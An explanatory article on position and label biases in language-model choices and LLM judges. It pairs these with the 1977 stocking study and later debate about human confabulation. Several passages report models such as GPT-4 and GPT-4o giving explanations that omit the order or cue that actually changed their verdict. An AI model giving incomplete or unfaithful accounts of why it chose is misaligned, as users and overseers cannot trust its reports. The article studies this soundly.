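# Position and order biases in language-model choices that explanations never mention

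## What a position bias is and how an explanation can omit it

A position bias is a systematic tendency to choose an option because of its place in a list, regardless of its content. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can show this bias when they answer multiple-choice questions, compare job applicants, or act as "LLM judges" that decide which of two texts is better. Many of these systems also explain their choices, but the explanations discuss the content of the options and seldom mention their order, even when a different order would have changed the choice. A 1977 psychology study described something similar in shoppers comparing stockings.

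The size of the bias varies a lot. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li et al., 2026) found that it was small in most of the largest models on English multiple-choice questions, and smaller still in models that reason at length before answering. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang et al., 2026) tested four models as judges of paired news summaries, and for one of them the order decided the winner in 53% of pairs.

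*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which OpenAI's GPT-4 compared two answers to a question about business etiquette in Japan, one from GPT-3.5 and one from a smaller model, Vicuna-13B. With the GPT-3.5 answer first, GPT-4 picked it, saying it was more detailed and organised and covered a wider range of topics, such as dress code. After the researchers swapped the answers, GPT-4 picked the Vicuna answer, saying it was more detailed and covered a wider range of topics, such as addressing people by their titles. Both answers are lists of seven points. Each explanation cites a real difference, since only the GPT-3.5 answer covers dress code and only the Vicuna answer covers titles, but neither mentions which answer came first.

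### How a model receives its options

A language model reads its options in a single prompt, so one option has to come before the other. Li and colleagues write this as a function that joins a question and a set of options into one sequence, in an order that somebody has to pick. A model without position bias would do equally well under every order. The judging prompt of Zheng, Chiang and colleagues starts with the instructions, followed by the user's question, Assistant A's answer and then Assistant B's answer, with a line announcing each answer. The instructions include a request not to let the order influence the decision.

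Option labels are short names, such as "A" and "B", that let a model state its choice in one character. Because A nearly always comes first, a model that picks A too often may favour either the first position or the letter itself. Label bias is the tendency to choose an option because of its letter or number, wherever the option appears. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, separated label bias from position bias by shuffling the letters, so that B might come first, and by removing the letters and having the model give the option's content.

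The distinction between position bias and label bias matters in practice. When Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested an early Claude model on pairs of similar answers, it chose whichever answer came first in 75.0% of cases. After they renamed the assistants in the prompt, that fell to 11.2%, and the model chose whichever answer came second in 28.7% of cases. Much of its apparent preference for the first position was a preference for the name "Assistant A". GPT-4's rate of choosing the first answer barely changed after the renaming (30.0% to 28.7%). The literature does not always separate the two biases. Li and colleagues keep the letters in alphabetical order while moving the correct answer, so the position bias they report includes any label bias.

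A prompt also determines whether the explanation comes before or after the choice. Models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token can depend only on the text before it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, point out that when a template asks for the scores first and the explanation second, as is common, the explanation cannot have supported the scores because it did not yet exist. They reversed the template. Reasoning that a model writes before its answer, known as a chain of thought, can affect the choice, but it does not rule out position bias. The model has already read both options in order before it writes its reasons, so the order can shape the reasons too. In the etiquette case, the reasons come first and the verdict follows from them both times.

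### Counting flips

In the basic experiment, called an order swap, researchers show the model the same options again in a different order and change nothing else. If the model has to pick a winner from two options, either the same text wins both times, whichever text comes first wins both times, or whichever comes second does. Primacy is a bias towards the first option, and recency is a bias towards the last. The flip rate is the share of pairs for which the swap changes which text wins.

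Here is an invented example. A judge sees 100 pairs of texts, each in both orders, and so gives 200 verdicts.

| Result over the two orders (invented) | Pairs | Verdicts for the first place |
|---|---|---|
| The same text wins both times | 70 | 70 |
| Whichever text is first wins | 22 | 44 |
| Whichever text is second wins | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 114 of 200 |

The flip rate is (22 + 8) / 100, or 30%. The net lean is (22 − 8) / 100, or 14 points towards the first place. The last column shows the same lean, with 114 of 200 verdicts (57%) going to the first place and 43% to the second. The judge contradicted itself on 30 pairs, and at least one of its two verdicts on each of those pairs is wrong, because swapping the texts cannot change which is better. Someone who saw only the 57% might underestimate this problem.

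A study therefore needs to report both the flip rate and the lean. A judge with 15 flips in each direction would have the same 30% flip rate but no lean. Real judges come close to both extremes. Zarei and colleagues found that when the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders on 52.25% of pairs, and whichever came second on 1.00%. For GPT-OSS-120b, with the summaries before the article, the figures were 11.33% and 12.33%, a flip rate of almost 24% with hardly any lean.

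Neither number shows whether order broke a tie or overturned a real preference. When researchers know the right answer, they can also report both-orders accuracy, the share of items on which the model picks the right option in both orders.

### Order effects and random variation

A flip after an order swap does not prove that order caused it, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it usually picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At zero, the software should always pick the most probable token, but in practice some variation remains. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each on identical prompts at temperature zero and found that between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed, depending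 on the judge. For the main judge, the rate rose to about 40% on items where its verdict changed at least once. The variation probably comes from how cloud servers batch and route requests, though Ayyagari did not test this.

A judge with no position bias can still have a flip rate above zero. If its choices on close calls vary from run to run, it will sometimes pick a different text when the order is swapped, just as often as when it sees the same order twice. Repeating the same order as well makes it possible to measure how much more often the choice changes after a swap than after a repeat.

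Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, tested four small open models on 100 pairs. Repeating the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the order changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge, so random variation explains none of those changes. Zarei and colleagues reran larger judges three times and found more mixed results. With GPT-4o-mini, repeating identical prompts changed 1.6% of verdicts, while the swap flipped 45 to 47% of pairs, so nearly all of the flipping came from order. With GPT-OSS-120b, which reasons before it answers, repeating identical prompts changed 14.9% of verdicts and the swap flipped 21 to 26% of pairs, so more than half of those flips could be chance.

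The direction of the flips helps distinguish position bias from random variation. Suppose a judge picks text X with probability *p* on any one run, whatever the order. The judge picks whichever text is first in both orders with probability *p*(1 − *p*), since X must win when it is first and lose when it is second. The judge picks whichever text is second in both orders with probability (1 − *p*)*p*, which is equal. Random variation is therefore equally likely to produce flips in favor of either position. In the invented example, the flips split 22 to 8, and 30 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven less than 2% of the time.

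The etiquette case had one run in each order, so on its own it could have been chance. But Zheng, Chiang and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 80 pairs of similar answers. It chose whichever answer came first in both orders on 24 pairs and whichever came second on 4, a split too uneven to be chance. An even split is harder to interpret. If choices flip with order more often than the repeat rate, order does matter, but it may favor the first place for some pairs and the second for the rest. Shaik and colleagues note that their flip rate cannot distinguish this from a general preference for one place.

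The term "flip rate" can mislead anyone comparing papers because it is used for different measurements. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) defines it over repeated trials under fixed conditions, and Ayyagari also uses it for identical reruns. Those figures measure only instability, while a flip rate over order swaps combines instability with order effects.

### The two-part test

An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that changed the choice. Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, split this into several requirements, including that the stated reasons affect the conclusion and that they are complete, meaning they cover all the relevant causes. An explanation that leaves out an order effect is incomplete. The praise for detail in the etiquette case may well have influenced the verdict, but the explanation would still be unfaithful if the order also influenced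 it.

Showing that an explanation omits a position bias requires two findings. Reordering the options must change the choice by more than rerunning the same order does, and the explanation must not give order as a reason. The acknowledgement rate measures the second, and *The Silent Judge* (2025) defines it as the share of explanations that mention a given factor as a reason for the choice. An explanation that begins "the first response is clearer" should not count as acknowledging order, because it mentions position only to identify the response.

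Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, applied the same logic to other irrelevant cues. They attached made-up notes to pairs of answers, for instance marking one as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, then swapped the notes and compared both the verdicts and the stated reasons. On factual questions, the swap moved GPT-4o's verdicts by 30 points in favour of the newer date, and none of its explanations acknowledged the date. The swap moved the verdicts of Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, by 32 points, and 57% of its explanations acknowledged the date. These are net figures, like the lean above, so the share of individual verdicts that changed may be higher. Because similar shifts in verdicts came with such different rates of acknowledgement, a study has to measure both. Many studies of order measure only the shift in verdicts. In the basic protocol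 of Zarei and colleagues, for example, the judge returns only a winner and a strength score, so there is no explanation to check.

Readers can't detect the omission from a single explanation, however carefully they read it, because they also need to know which option the model picks when the order changes. Someone who read only GPT-4's first verdict on the etiquette answers could check that dress code appears in one answer and not in the other, and would be satisfied with the explanation. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) has an example from lending, in which adding one sentence about the applicant's religion changes a model's decision on a loan, but religion never appears in the reasoning. In one version the model treats the applicant's ratio of debt to income as an insurmountable concern, and in the other it concludes that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighs that concern. Either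 passage would pass for ordinary credit analysis on its own.

An explanation is also not at fault for omitting order when order had no effect. In 70 of the 100 invented pairs, the same text won both times. Order did not decide those verdicts, so an explanation that cited it as the deciding reason would be unfaithful. The acknowledgement rate should therefore be calculated from the other 30 pairs, since including all 100 would make a judge look worse than it is. If reruns in the same order suggest that about three of the 30 flips were chance, nobody can tell which three, so we can conclude that explanations in this group omit the effect of order, but not that any particular one does.

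## The stocking study of 1977 and its critics

The best-known human case of an unmentioned position bias takes up only a few lines of a long review article, *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices, so the reasons they give must come from somewhere else. Most of the article surveys other people's experiments. To fill gaps in that evidence, the two psychologists, then at the University of Michigan, ran a series of small studies, two of them in shops.

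### Nightgowns and stockings

Under the guise of a consumer survey, interviewers asked passers-by which of four articles of clothing was the best quality. In one study, 378 people compared four different nightgowns. In the other, 52 people compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. After each person chose, the interviewer asked why.

In both studies, people chose the right-most article far more often than chance would predict. With the stockings, they preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Without any position bias, each pair would have received about 13 of the 52 choices. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it, and they usually looked worried by the question.

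Nisbett and Wilson found the position effect by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to manipulate the smell of the garments. They admitted that its cause was not obvious, but guessed that people "shop around" out of habit, holding off on the things they see early, on the left, in favour of the things they see later, on the right. A fuller report by Wilson and Nisbett in 1978 covered four experiments and also concluded that people's accounts of what influenced them are highly inaccurate.

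The stocking study passes the first part of the two-part test without an order swap, because the stockings were identical and little besides position could favour one pair over another. But each person saw one row, once, so the bias is visible only in the totals. About a quarter of people would have picked the right-most pair by chance, and they were correct to deny that position had influenced them, but nobody can tell who they were. The nightgown study is harder to assess because the gowns differed, and the article doesn't give a ratio for them or describe how their positions varied.

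### Reporting a plausible cause

Nisbett and Wilson wanted to explain how people can answer questions about their reasons quickly and fluently without access to the real causes. They proposed that a person asked "why did you choose that?" judges which causes would plausibly lead to such a choice, using ideas from their culture, and reports the best candidate, rather than searching for a memory of choosing. Someone who says a party was fun because of the people there may only have asked why people in general enjoy parties, and then checked that no enemies were present.

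Knit, sheerness and weave are plausible reasons for liking a pair of stockings, unlike its position on a table. Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 article includes "knit, sheerness, and weave" among its examples of plausible reasons, though later writers sometimes present the phrase as the shoppers' own answers. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be especially blind to what they called the mechanics of judgment, which include position, the order of a series, and contrast with whatever came just before. They wrote that it seems outrageous that a nightgown's place in a series could affect a judgment of its quality. They also thought the bias depended on this blindness, since people who knew about it would try to correct for it.

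The theory allows that people sometimes explain their reactions correctly. If a stranger hits someone, the victim will dislike the stranger and correctly say why. Reports should be accurate when the real cause is plausible and easy to notice, and when there are few other plausible causes.

An experiment with word pairs illustrates the other case, in which people notice a cause but do not recognise it as one. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 male students memorise a list of pairs, some of which were meant to prompt particular answers later. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for instance, were expected to be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight prompting pairs worked, on average doubling the frequency of the target answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but when asked why they had given each answer, they almost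 never mentioned the pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

When the researchers asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that they had probably had an effect. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that this was real awareness, and they calculated an "awareness ratio" for each target word to check:

awareness ratio = students who reported an influence ÷ students whom the pairs influenced

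The second number estimates how many students the pair influenced. It is the number who gave the target answer after learning the pair, minus the number who gave it without learning the pair. Suppose that, in two groups of equal size, 12 students who learned "ocean-moon" say "Tide" and so do 8 who did not. The pair influenced about 4 people. If 9 of the 12 say that it influenced them, the ratio is 9/4, or 225%. The real ratios ran from 0 to 244%. For some words nobody reported an influence that did exist, and for others many more people reported one than the pairs had probably affected. The average could therefore be near 100% even if the reports had little to do with who was influenced. The acknowledgement rate has the same problem, because an explanation can mention a factor without being based on any information that the factor mattered.

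The most direct test of the theory came from an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five facts: whether the file said the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how each fact had affected each rating. A separate group of "observers" never saw a file and only guessed how such facts would affect such ratings. If readers have private access to how they make their judgments, their accounts should be more accurate than the observers' guesses.

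| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of readers' reports with the true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Readers were accurate about intelligence, where the culture has clear rules about what should count, but the observers were just as accurate (0.98). Both groups were wrong about the other ratings in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a correct report is no evidence of self-knowledge unless it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. Each correlation compares averages for only five facts, so the exact values deserve little weight, though the gap between 0.94 and the rest is large.

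Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be mistaken, so these studies do not measure how often people are wrong in ordinary life. They added that they had mostly failed to predict which factors would influence people, both expecting effects that did not appear and missing ones that did. The smell of the garments was one of several factors they wrongly expected to matter.

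### Position or order of inspection

The most relevant objection to the stocking study is that position may not have caused the shoppers' choices. In *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), the psychologists Newell and Shanks describe a version of this objection that they credit to a 1978 reply by Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller. People usually look at a row of objects one at a time, from left to right, and Wilson and Nisbett confirmed in 1978 that the shoppers did so. Suppose the shoppers preferred each new pair unless it was worse than the last one. If they found no pair worse than the one before, they would switch each time and end up choosing the fourth pair, on the far right.

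On this account the shoppers were comparing quality, so they were correct to cite it and to deny that position had influenced them. Position mattered only because it set the order of inspection. Newell and Shanks compare the shopper to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced the choice. The interviewers never asked about the step-by-step comparison. Newell and Shanks argue that they would have had to ask, and hear people deny that too, to show an unconscious influence.

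If everyone had followed this rule exactly and seen no differences, all 52 people would have chosen the right-most pair, so the real process must have been looser. A shopper might instead move from left to right, comparing a current favourite with the next pair each time and, unable to tell them apart, choosing by a mental coin toss. The left-most pair is chosen only if it wins three tosses, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, while the right-most pair needs to win only one, with a probability of 1/2. This four-to-one ratio is close to what Nisbett and Wilson reported, even though no toss favours the later pair. Many other rules would give the same ratio, so the match does not confirm this one. But it does show that a large surplus of choices on the right does not prove that people are drawn to the right.

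The argument is good as a defence of the shoppers' self-knowledge. It is weaker as a defence of their explanations. If a nightgown wins on the right and would have lost on the left, someone who hears only that it was the best quality has no way of knowing that. The same goes for the flats: if the person would have taken a different one after viewing them in reverse, the order made a difference to the outcome, whatever the person was thinking. By the standard of faithfulness applied to language models, then, the shoppers' answers were incomplete even if Newell and Shanks are right about how they chose. (Models read their options in sequence as well, so a similar defence might be open to them.)

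The philosopher Louise Antony raised a different difficulty in a commentary on Newell and Shanks. She asked why, if people were following a left-to-right rule, nobody reported it. Her answer is that the study was "a virtual invitation to confabulation". The stockings were identical, so people had no good reason to prefer any of them, and any reason they gave would be wrong. She calls these conditions degraded and compares judging introspection by them to judging colour vision in dim light. In her view, people may know their reasons perfectly well when they have some.

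Antony concedes that a fair test would be hard to design, because the researcher would need to know independently what someone's reason was. But the nightgown study at least avoids the problem of identical goods, because the gowns differed and people could have had real reasons for choosing one. People still chose the right-most gown disproportionately often, and no one mentioned its position. The critics concentrate on the stockings and say little about the nightgown study, which was larger. Position may only have broken ties between gowns that people liked equally, or it may have overturned real preferences. The published account gives too little detail to tell which.

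### What the shoppers could have reported

The shoppers' denials that position affected their choices are weaker evidence than their failure to mention it. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people in the position study may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish. John Adair and Barry Spinner argued similarly in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) that the 1977 data do not hold up when analyzed for demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment that suggest what answer the researcher wants. They also considered the 1977 paper's review of earlier research selective and its comparison with observers confounded.

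Embarrassment explains less well why participants didn't mention position, since nobody had raised it when the interviewers first asked for reasons. The wording of the question could explain it, because someone who is asked which article is the best quality, and then why, will naturally talk about the article. Nisbett and Wilson similarly observed that, more generally, a question about an object draws attention to the object's properties and away from its surroundings.

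Memory is another possible explanation. Newell and Shanks list four requirements for a fair test of awareness. Embarrassment and similar pressures should not distort the answers, the question should concern the information that drove the choice, it should come during the choice or straight after, and the person should have good cues for remembering. They cite earlier work, including that of Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who made memory the central issue in 1980. People can report a thought only if they had it and can still retrieve it. A shopper who sees one row of stockings never compares it with a different arrangement, so has no memory of position making a difference. Only the researchers could make that comparison, using their totals. When asked about position, the shopper can do little but theorise, which is what Nisbett and Wilson say people do.

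This objection accepts most of the 1977 findings but disputes how far they extend. The interviewers questioned shoppers straight after the choice, so forgetting probably doesn't fully explain why shoppers didn't mention position. But the interviewers asked what caused the choice, and they might have learned more by having shoppers talk through the comparison as they made it. A shopper who says "this one seems about the same, so I'll take this one" has reported the step that led to the right-hand pair, even without mentioning position.

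*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, extends this argument. It argues that introspection concerns the process of deciding, but sceptics fault it for missing the causes of that process. The article calls this mistake the fallacy of equivocal targets. A second mistake, the fallacy of equivocal mechanisms, is to treat introspection as the same thing as reasoning about oneself or looking back on a decision.

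Nisbett and Wilson would have agreed with part of this. They accepted that people know what they are attending to, feeling and planning, and often know the intermediate results of their thinking. But they denied that people have access to the process that produces those results, and the 2025 article disputes this. The disagreement matters less than it seems to for anyone who relies on explanations. If introspection cannot reach the causes of a choice, the shoppers did not fail at introspecting, but when asked for a cause they still gave one, with no hint that they might not know it.

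### Replies and later evidence

Newell and Shanks concluded broadly from cases like this one that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions. They also rejected the claim that outsiders can explain people's choices as well as the people themselves can, citing three studies from the 1980s in which people explained their own choices better than outsiders did. Those studies weaken the strongest form of the result from the job applicant experiment, but people and outsiders may still do equally badly in many cases.

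Sher and Winkielman (2014) agreed that a claim of unconscious influence is only as good as the measure of awareness behind it, but thought Newell and Shanks had understated the evidence. In their view, the mind's architecture makes it likely that what people know will sometimes differ from what they can report. In *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, Shanks and Newell kept their position, including the point that a distant cause is irrelevant if it leads to a belief the person can report. But they conceded that people may construct their reports after a decision, and that even a report given at the time may not describe what caused it. This concession affects their own account of the stockings. If a shopper could have concluded after choosing that the last pair was better, saying so is weak evidence that a comparison of quality produced the choice.

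The study has had few direct follow-ups despite its fame. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) described the 1977 article as perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, and observed that no empirical research programme was continuing its work. They themselves study choice blindness by secretly switching what a person has chosen and then asking for the reasons.

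In one such experiment, people rated their agreement with moral statements, and the researchers then reversed some of the statements before reading them back. 69% of participants accepted at least one of two altered answers. Two people who had agreed that an action can be permissible even if it might harm the innocent then explained why the innocent must never be hurt. The experiment avoids a weakness of the stocking study, because the researchers knew each person's original answer, and an argument for the opposite view could not have been the reason for it. However, the experiment did not test the effect of position, and some participants may not have held firm views to begin with.

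People do not always favour the item on the right. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, a report of two field studies, lists experiments in which people favoured the middle when choosing among highlighter pens, chairs, chewing gum, pictures and questionnaire options. *Order in Choice Effects of Serial Position on Preferences* describes a large experiment in which Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues had people taste two to five wines, one at a time, and found a large advantage for the first.

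The wine result is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the inspection account. The tasters tried the wines strictly in sequence, so if they had switched to any wine no worse than the previous one, they would have favoured the final wine. Either people use different rules for wine and stockings, or other factors, such as memory of the first taste, can outweigh the rule. The 1977 study is therefore good evidence that position can sway a human choice, but it is a weak basis for predicting which position people will favour.

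### The paradigm of confabulation

Doctors use "confabulation" for the false stories that some patients with brain damage tell without meaning to deceive. Philosophers also apply it to healthy people who sincerely explain their own attitudes or choices without knowing the real cause. *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge* (2018) calls the stocking study the paradigm example, and defines confabulation roughly as the expression of an ill-grounded belief. The shoppers formed their belief because an interviewer asked for a reason, so their confabulation counts as "provoked" rather than spontaneous.

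Some of the students who agreed that the word pairs had affected them were probably right, but if they were only judging that such an effect sounded plausible, they were confabulating too. Whether someone is confabulating depends on how they arrive at an explanation, so checking whether the explanation is true will not always expose confabulation.

Philosophers disagree about why people do this. Nisbett and Wilson consider it an honest error of inference. People explain themselves with the same theories they apply to others, and sometimes the theory does not fit. A second view is that people want to avoid the embarrassment of saying "I don't know". The 2018 article objects that people also confabulate in private. Timothy Wilson and colleagues told participants that nobody would ever read their answers, then had them write down reasons for their attitudes. The participants still gave mistaken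 reasons.

The article itself proposes that people feel obliged to have reasons for their attitudes and to know what those reasons are. When they can't find any, their wish to have met this obligation leads them to a plausible substitute. This would explain why confabulated answers so often justify the choice ("it is sheerer") rather than just give a cause ("I tend to pick whatever I see last"). It would also explain why people see bias more readily in others than in themselves, which the inference account has trouble explaining if people use the same method to explain everyone. The article acknowledges that nobody has directly tested whether people wrongly attribute reasons to themselves more readily than to others.

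The stockings may be a less secure example than their status suggests. The 2018 article argues that the shoppers could not have based their preference on a perceived reason, because the stockings were all the same. But identical objects can look different to someone who handles them one after another and expects one to be the best. If some shoppers compared the pairs in turn and chose the last because they believed it was slightly finer, they were right about why they chose it, even though the belief was mistaken.

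## Multiple-choice questions: favoured letters and favoured places

Multiple-choice questions have labels and a right answer, which the stockings in the 1977 study lacked. Researchers can therefore check whether reordering the options makes a model miss a question it would otherwise get right. They can also check whether the model favours a place in the list or the letter printed there.

Most of the questions come from benchmarks, the standard question sets used to compare models. MMLU, one of the most common, has about 14,000 four-option questions across 57 subjects. The prompt gives a question, lists the options after the letters A to D and ends with "Answer:". Researchers usually take the letter the model rates most probable as its answer. This involves no random sampling, so sampling cannot explain why an answer changes when the options are reordered.

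Suppose the correct answer is B, but a model gives A a probability of 40%, B 35%, C 15% and D 10%. A small bias towards A could be the whole reason for the mistake, in which case swapping the text of options A and B would correct it. The bias could be towards the letter A, wherever it appears (label bias), or towards the first option, whatever its letter (position bias).

### Moving the options

Testing the options in only one order cannot distinguish a preference for a letter from a preference for a place. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a question-answering system that chose D on 22 of 50 questions, about twice as often as expected by chance. Asking each question in three orders and taking a majority vote changed four answers and raised accuracy from 84% to 92%. But D was the last letter in every order, so the system may have favoured either the letter D or the last place.

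Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, measured how far reordering the options could raise or lower a model's score. They gave GPT-4 and InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, five sets of questions with three to five options, and used the right answers to find the orders that helped and hurt each model most. On logic puzzles, GPT-4 scored 92.3% in the original order, 97.3% in the best orders and 84.2% in the worst. InstructGPT scored 64.0%, 98.7% and 24.6%. These extremes reflect ignorance as well as bias, because a model that guessed at random would, given enough orders, get nearly every question right in some orders and wrong in others.

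Zheng, Zhou and colleagues ran a simpler test on MMLU, moving every correct answer to the same letter. Accuracy changed by up to 31 points:

| Model | Original order | All answers at A | At B | At C | At D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Falcon-40B, instruction-tuned | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| Llama-2-70B | 64.0% | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% |
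| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

Llama-30B was 14 points behind GPT-3.5-turbo with the answers in their original order, but ahead when every correct answer was placed at A. The models also favoured different letters, so no single arrangement of the answers would have been fair to all of them.

### Changing or removing the letters

To find out whether letters or places were responsible, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues grouped the questions by the letter of the correct answer and calculated the model's accuracy on each group. They measured bias as the standard deviation of these accuracies, which is zero if the model does equally well at every letter. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 percentage points.

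Shuffling the letters still left a spread of 5.1, although a preference for a place should have mostly averaged out because each letter now appeared in every place. Removing the letters reduced the spread to 1.0. The paper concludes that label bias, which it calls token bias, was the main cause.

Among the other models, Llama-30B and Falcon-40B still had a pronounced bias without letters, and Llama-2-70B's bias rose slightly on two of the three benchmarks, which suggests that its label bias and position bias had partly cancelled each other out. Removing the letters also meant that, for the open models, researchers had to compare the probabilities of whole options instead of single letters, so some of the change in bias may come from the new scoring method.

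Letters can also limit a position bias. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) had models write multiple-choice questions and recorded where they put the correct answer. When the options had letters, the favoured position varied between models. Llama models favoured A, for instance, and Qwen3 models tended to favour B. Without letters, the correct answers shifted towards first place across the models.

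### Dividing out the preference for a letter

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues also devised a correction called PriDe. It assumes that the probability a model gives to a letter is proportional to the product of two factors. The first is a prior, which is how much the model favours the letter regardless of the option beside it. The second is the probability the model would give that option based on its content alone.

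Here is the correction with two options and invented numbers.

1. Ask a question in both orders. With text X at A and text Y at B, the model gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. After a swap, it gives each letter 0.5.
2. Take the geometric mean of each letter's probabilities, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. For A this is √(0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.67, and for B it is √(0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.22.
3. Rescale the results to add up to 1, which gives a prior of 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. Each text has appeared once at each letter, so the content affects both means equally and cancels out.
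4. Repeat this for a small sample of questions, such as 5% of the benchmark, and average the priors.
5. Ask every other question once, divide each letter's probability by its prior, and rescale.

Suppose the average prior is also 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, and on a new question the model gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. Dividing by the prior gives 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8 for A and 0.4 / 0.25 = 1.6 for B, or 33% and 67% after rescaling, so the answer changes to B. If the model had given A 0.9 and B 0.1, the corrected figures would be 75% and 25%, and the answer would still be A. The real corrections likewise mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence, usually to its second choice.

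With four options, the first step uses four orders, each shifting the options by one place. The method needs no answer key, but it can't distinguish label bias from position bias, because the letters keep their usual places and the prior includes both.

However, removing a model's overall lean does not make its answers stable. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks, asking each question in every rotation of its options. It proves that a common measure of bias, the unevenness of a model's answers across the letters, equals the flip rate multiplied by the unevenness of the answers to the questions that flip. The flip rate here is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes in at least one rotation.

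The invented judge from earlier flipped on 30 of 100 pairs. In the 60 verdicts on those pairs, it chose the answer in first place 44 times (73%), about 23 points more than an even split. Multiplying those 23 points by the share of pairs that flipped, 0.30, gives the lean across all 200 verdicts, which is 7 points (57% against 50%).

Prior correction roughly halved the effect of the correct answer's letter on accuracy but barely changed the flip rate. Another method, which combines the probabilities from an order and its reverse, also roughly halved that effect and removed about a third of the flips, though partly by making the model choose the same wrong option each time. The two methods would have looked equally good if judged only by the letter's effect on accuracy.

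The remaining flips are also evidence against PriDe's main assumption, that each letter has the same pull on every question. If that were true, dividing by the pull would leave only the model's belief in the content, and reordering the options would not change its answers. The pull therefore probably varies from question to question.

### Bias and uncertainty

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had already proposed that order matters when a model is unsure which of its top two or three options is right, and that the favoured place depends on the question. One question whose answer changed with the order was about what most items in shops are, even when they are on sale, and its options included "overpriced" and "expensive". When the researchers asked the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, the models answered yes for over 94% of the questions that order affected.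 That figure is hard to interpret without the rate for questions that order did not affect.

Ok and colleagues compared questions where the model's answer changed when the options were reordered with questions where it did not. In about 85% of such pairs, the question with the changed answer had the smaller gap in probability between its two most probable options. This held even among questions that the model got wrong in every order, so accuracy alone does not explain the link. They leave open whether uncertainty causes the changes.

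Changing the uncertainty directly gives better evidence of a cause. Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025), in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, gave five models 7,609 Italian questions with two options each, in both orders. In the easy version, which included a passage containing the answer, Google's Gemini 1.5 scored 93.0% when the correct answer was first and 90.9% when it was second. Without the passage, it scored 76.5% and 61.2%.

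In the hardest version, both options were irrelevant to the question, so neither was correct. The researchers arbitrarily chose one option to track, and Microsoft's Phi-4 picked it 70.5% of the time when it was first and 28.8% when it was second. Gemma 3, another Google model, favoured the second position, with 41.1% and 59.0%. As with the four identical pairs of stockings, order could only break a tie. The version without the passage is more worrying, because one answer was correct and order still affected how often the models picked it.

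All five models favoured the second option when choosing the more persuasive of two replies from an online debate forum. Gemma 3 picked the reply that had changed the original poster's mind in 30.2% of cases when that reply came first and 82.3% when it came second. Labruna and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models may have learned from online discussions that the stronger argument often comes later as a rebuttal.

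### Forcing the answer into each place

A model's preference for a letter or position can also look like knowledge. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested whether models could answer questions from Ukraine's examination for judges without seeing the questions. Sometimes the wording of the options reveals the answer. One question asks which acts a child under 14 may perform independently. The right option is "perform minor everyday transactions", while a wrong one replaces "minor" with "various", which doesn't match the wording of the law.

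A small Llama model scored 29.2% with the questions hidden, compared with 25% for chance. Its score came almost entirely from choosing A, which it did 92% of the time. A was the correct answer to 29.0% of the questions.

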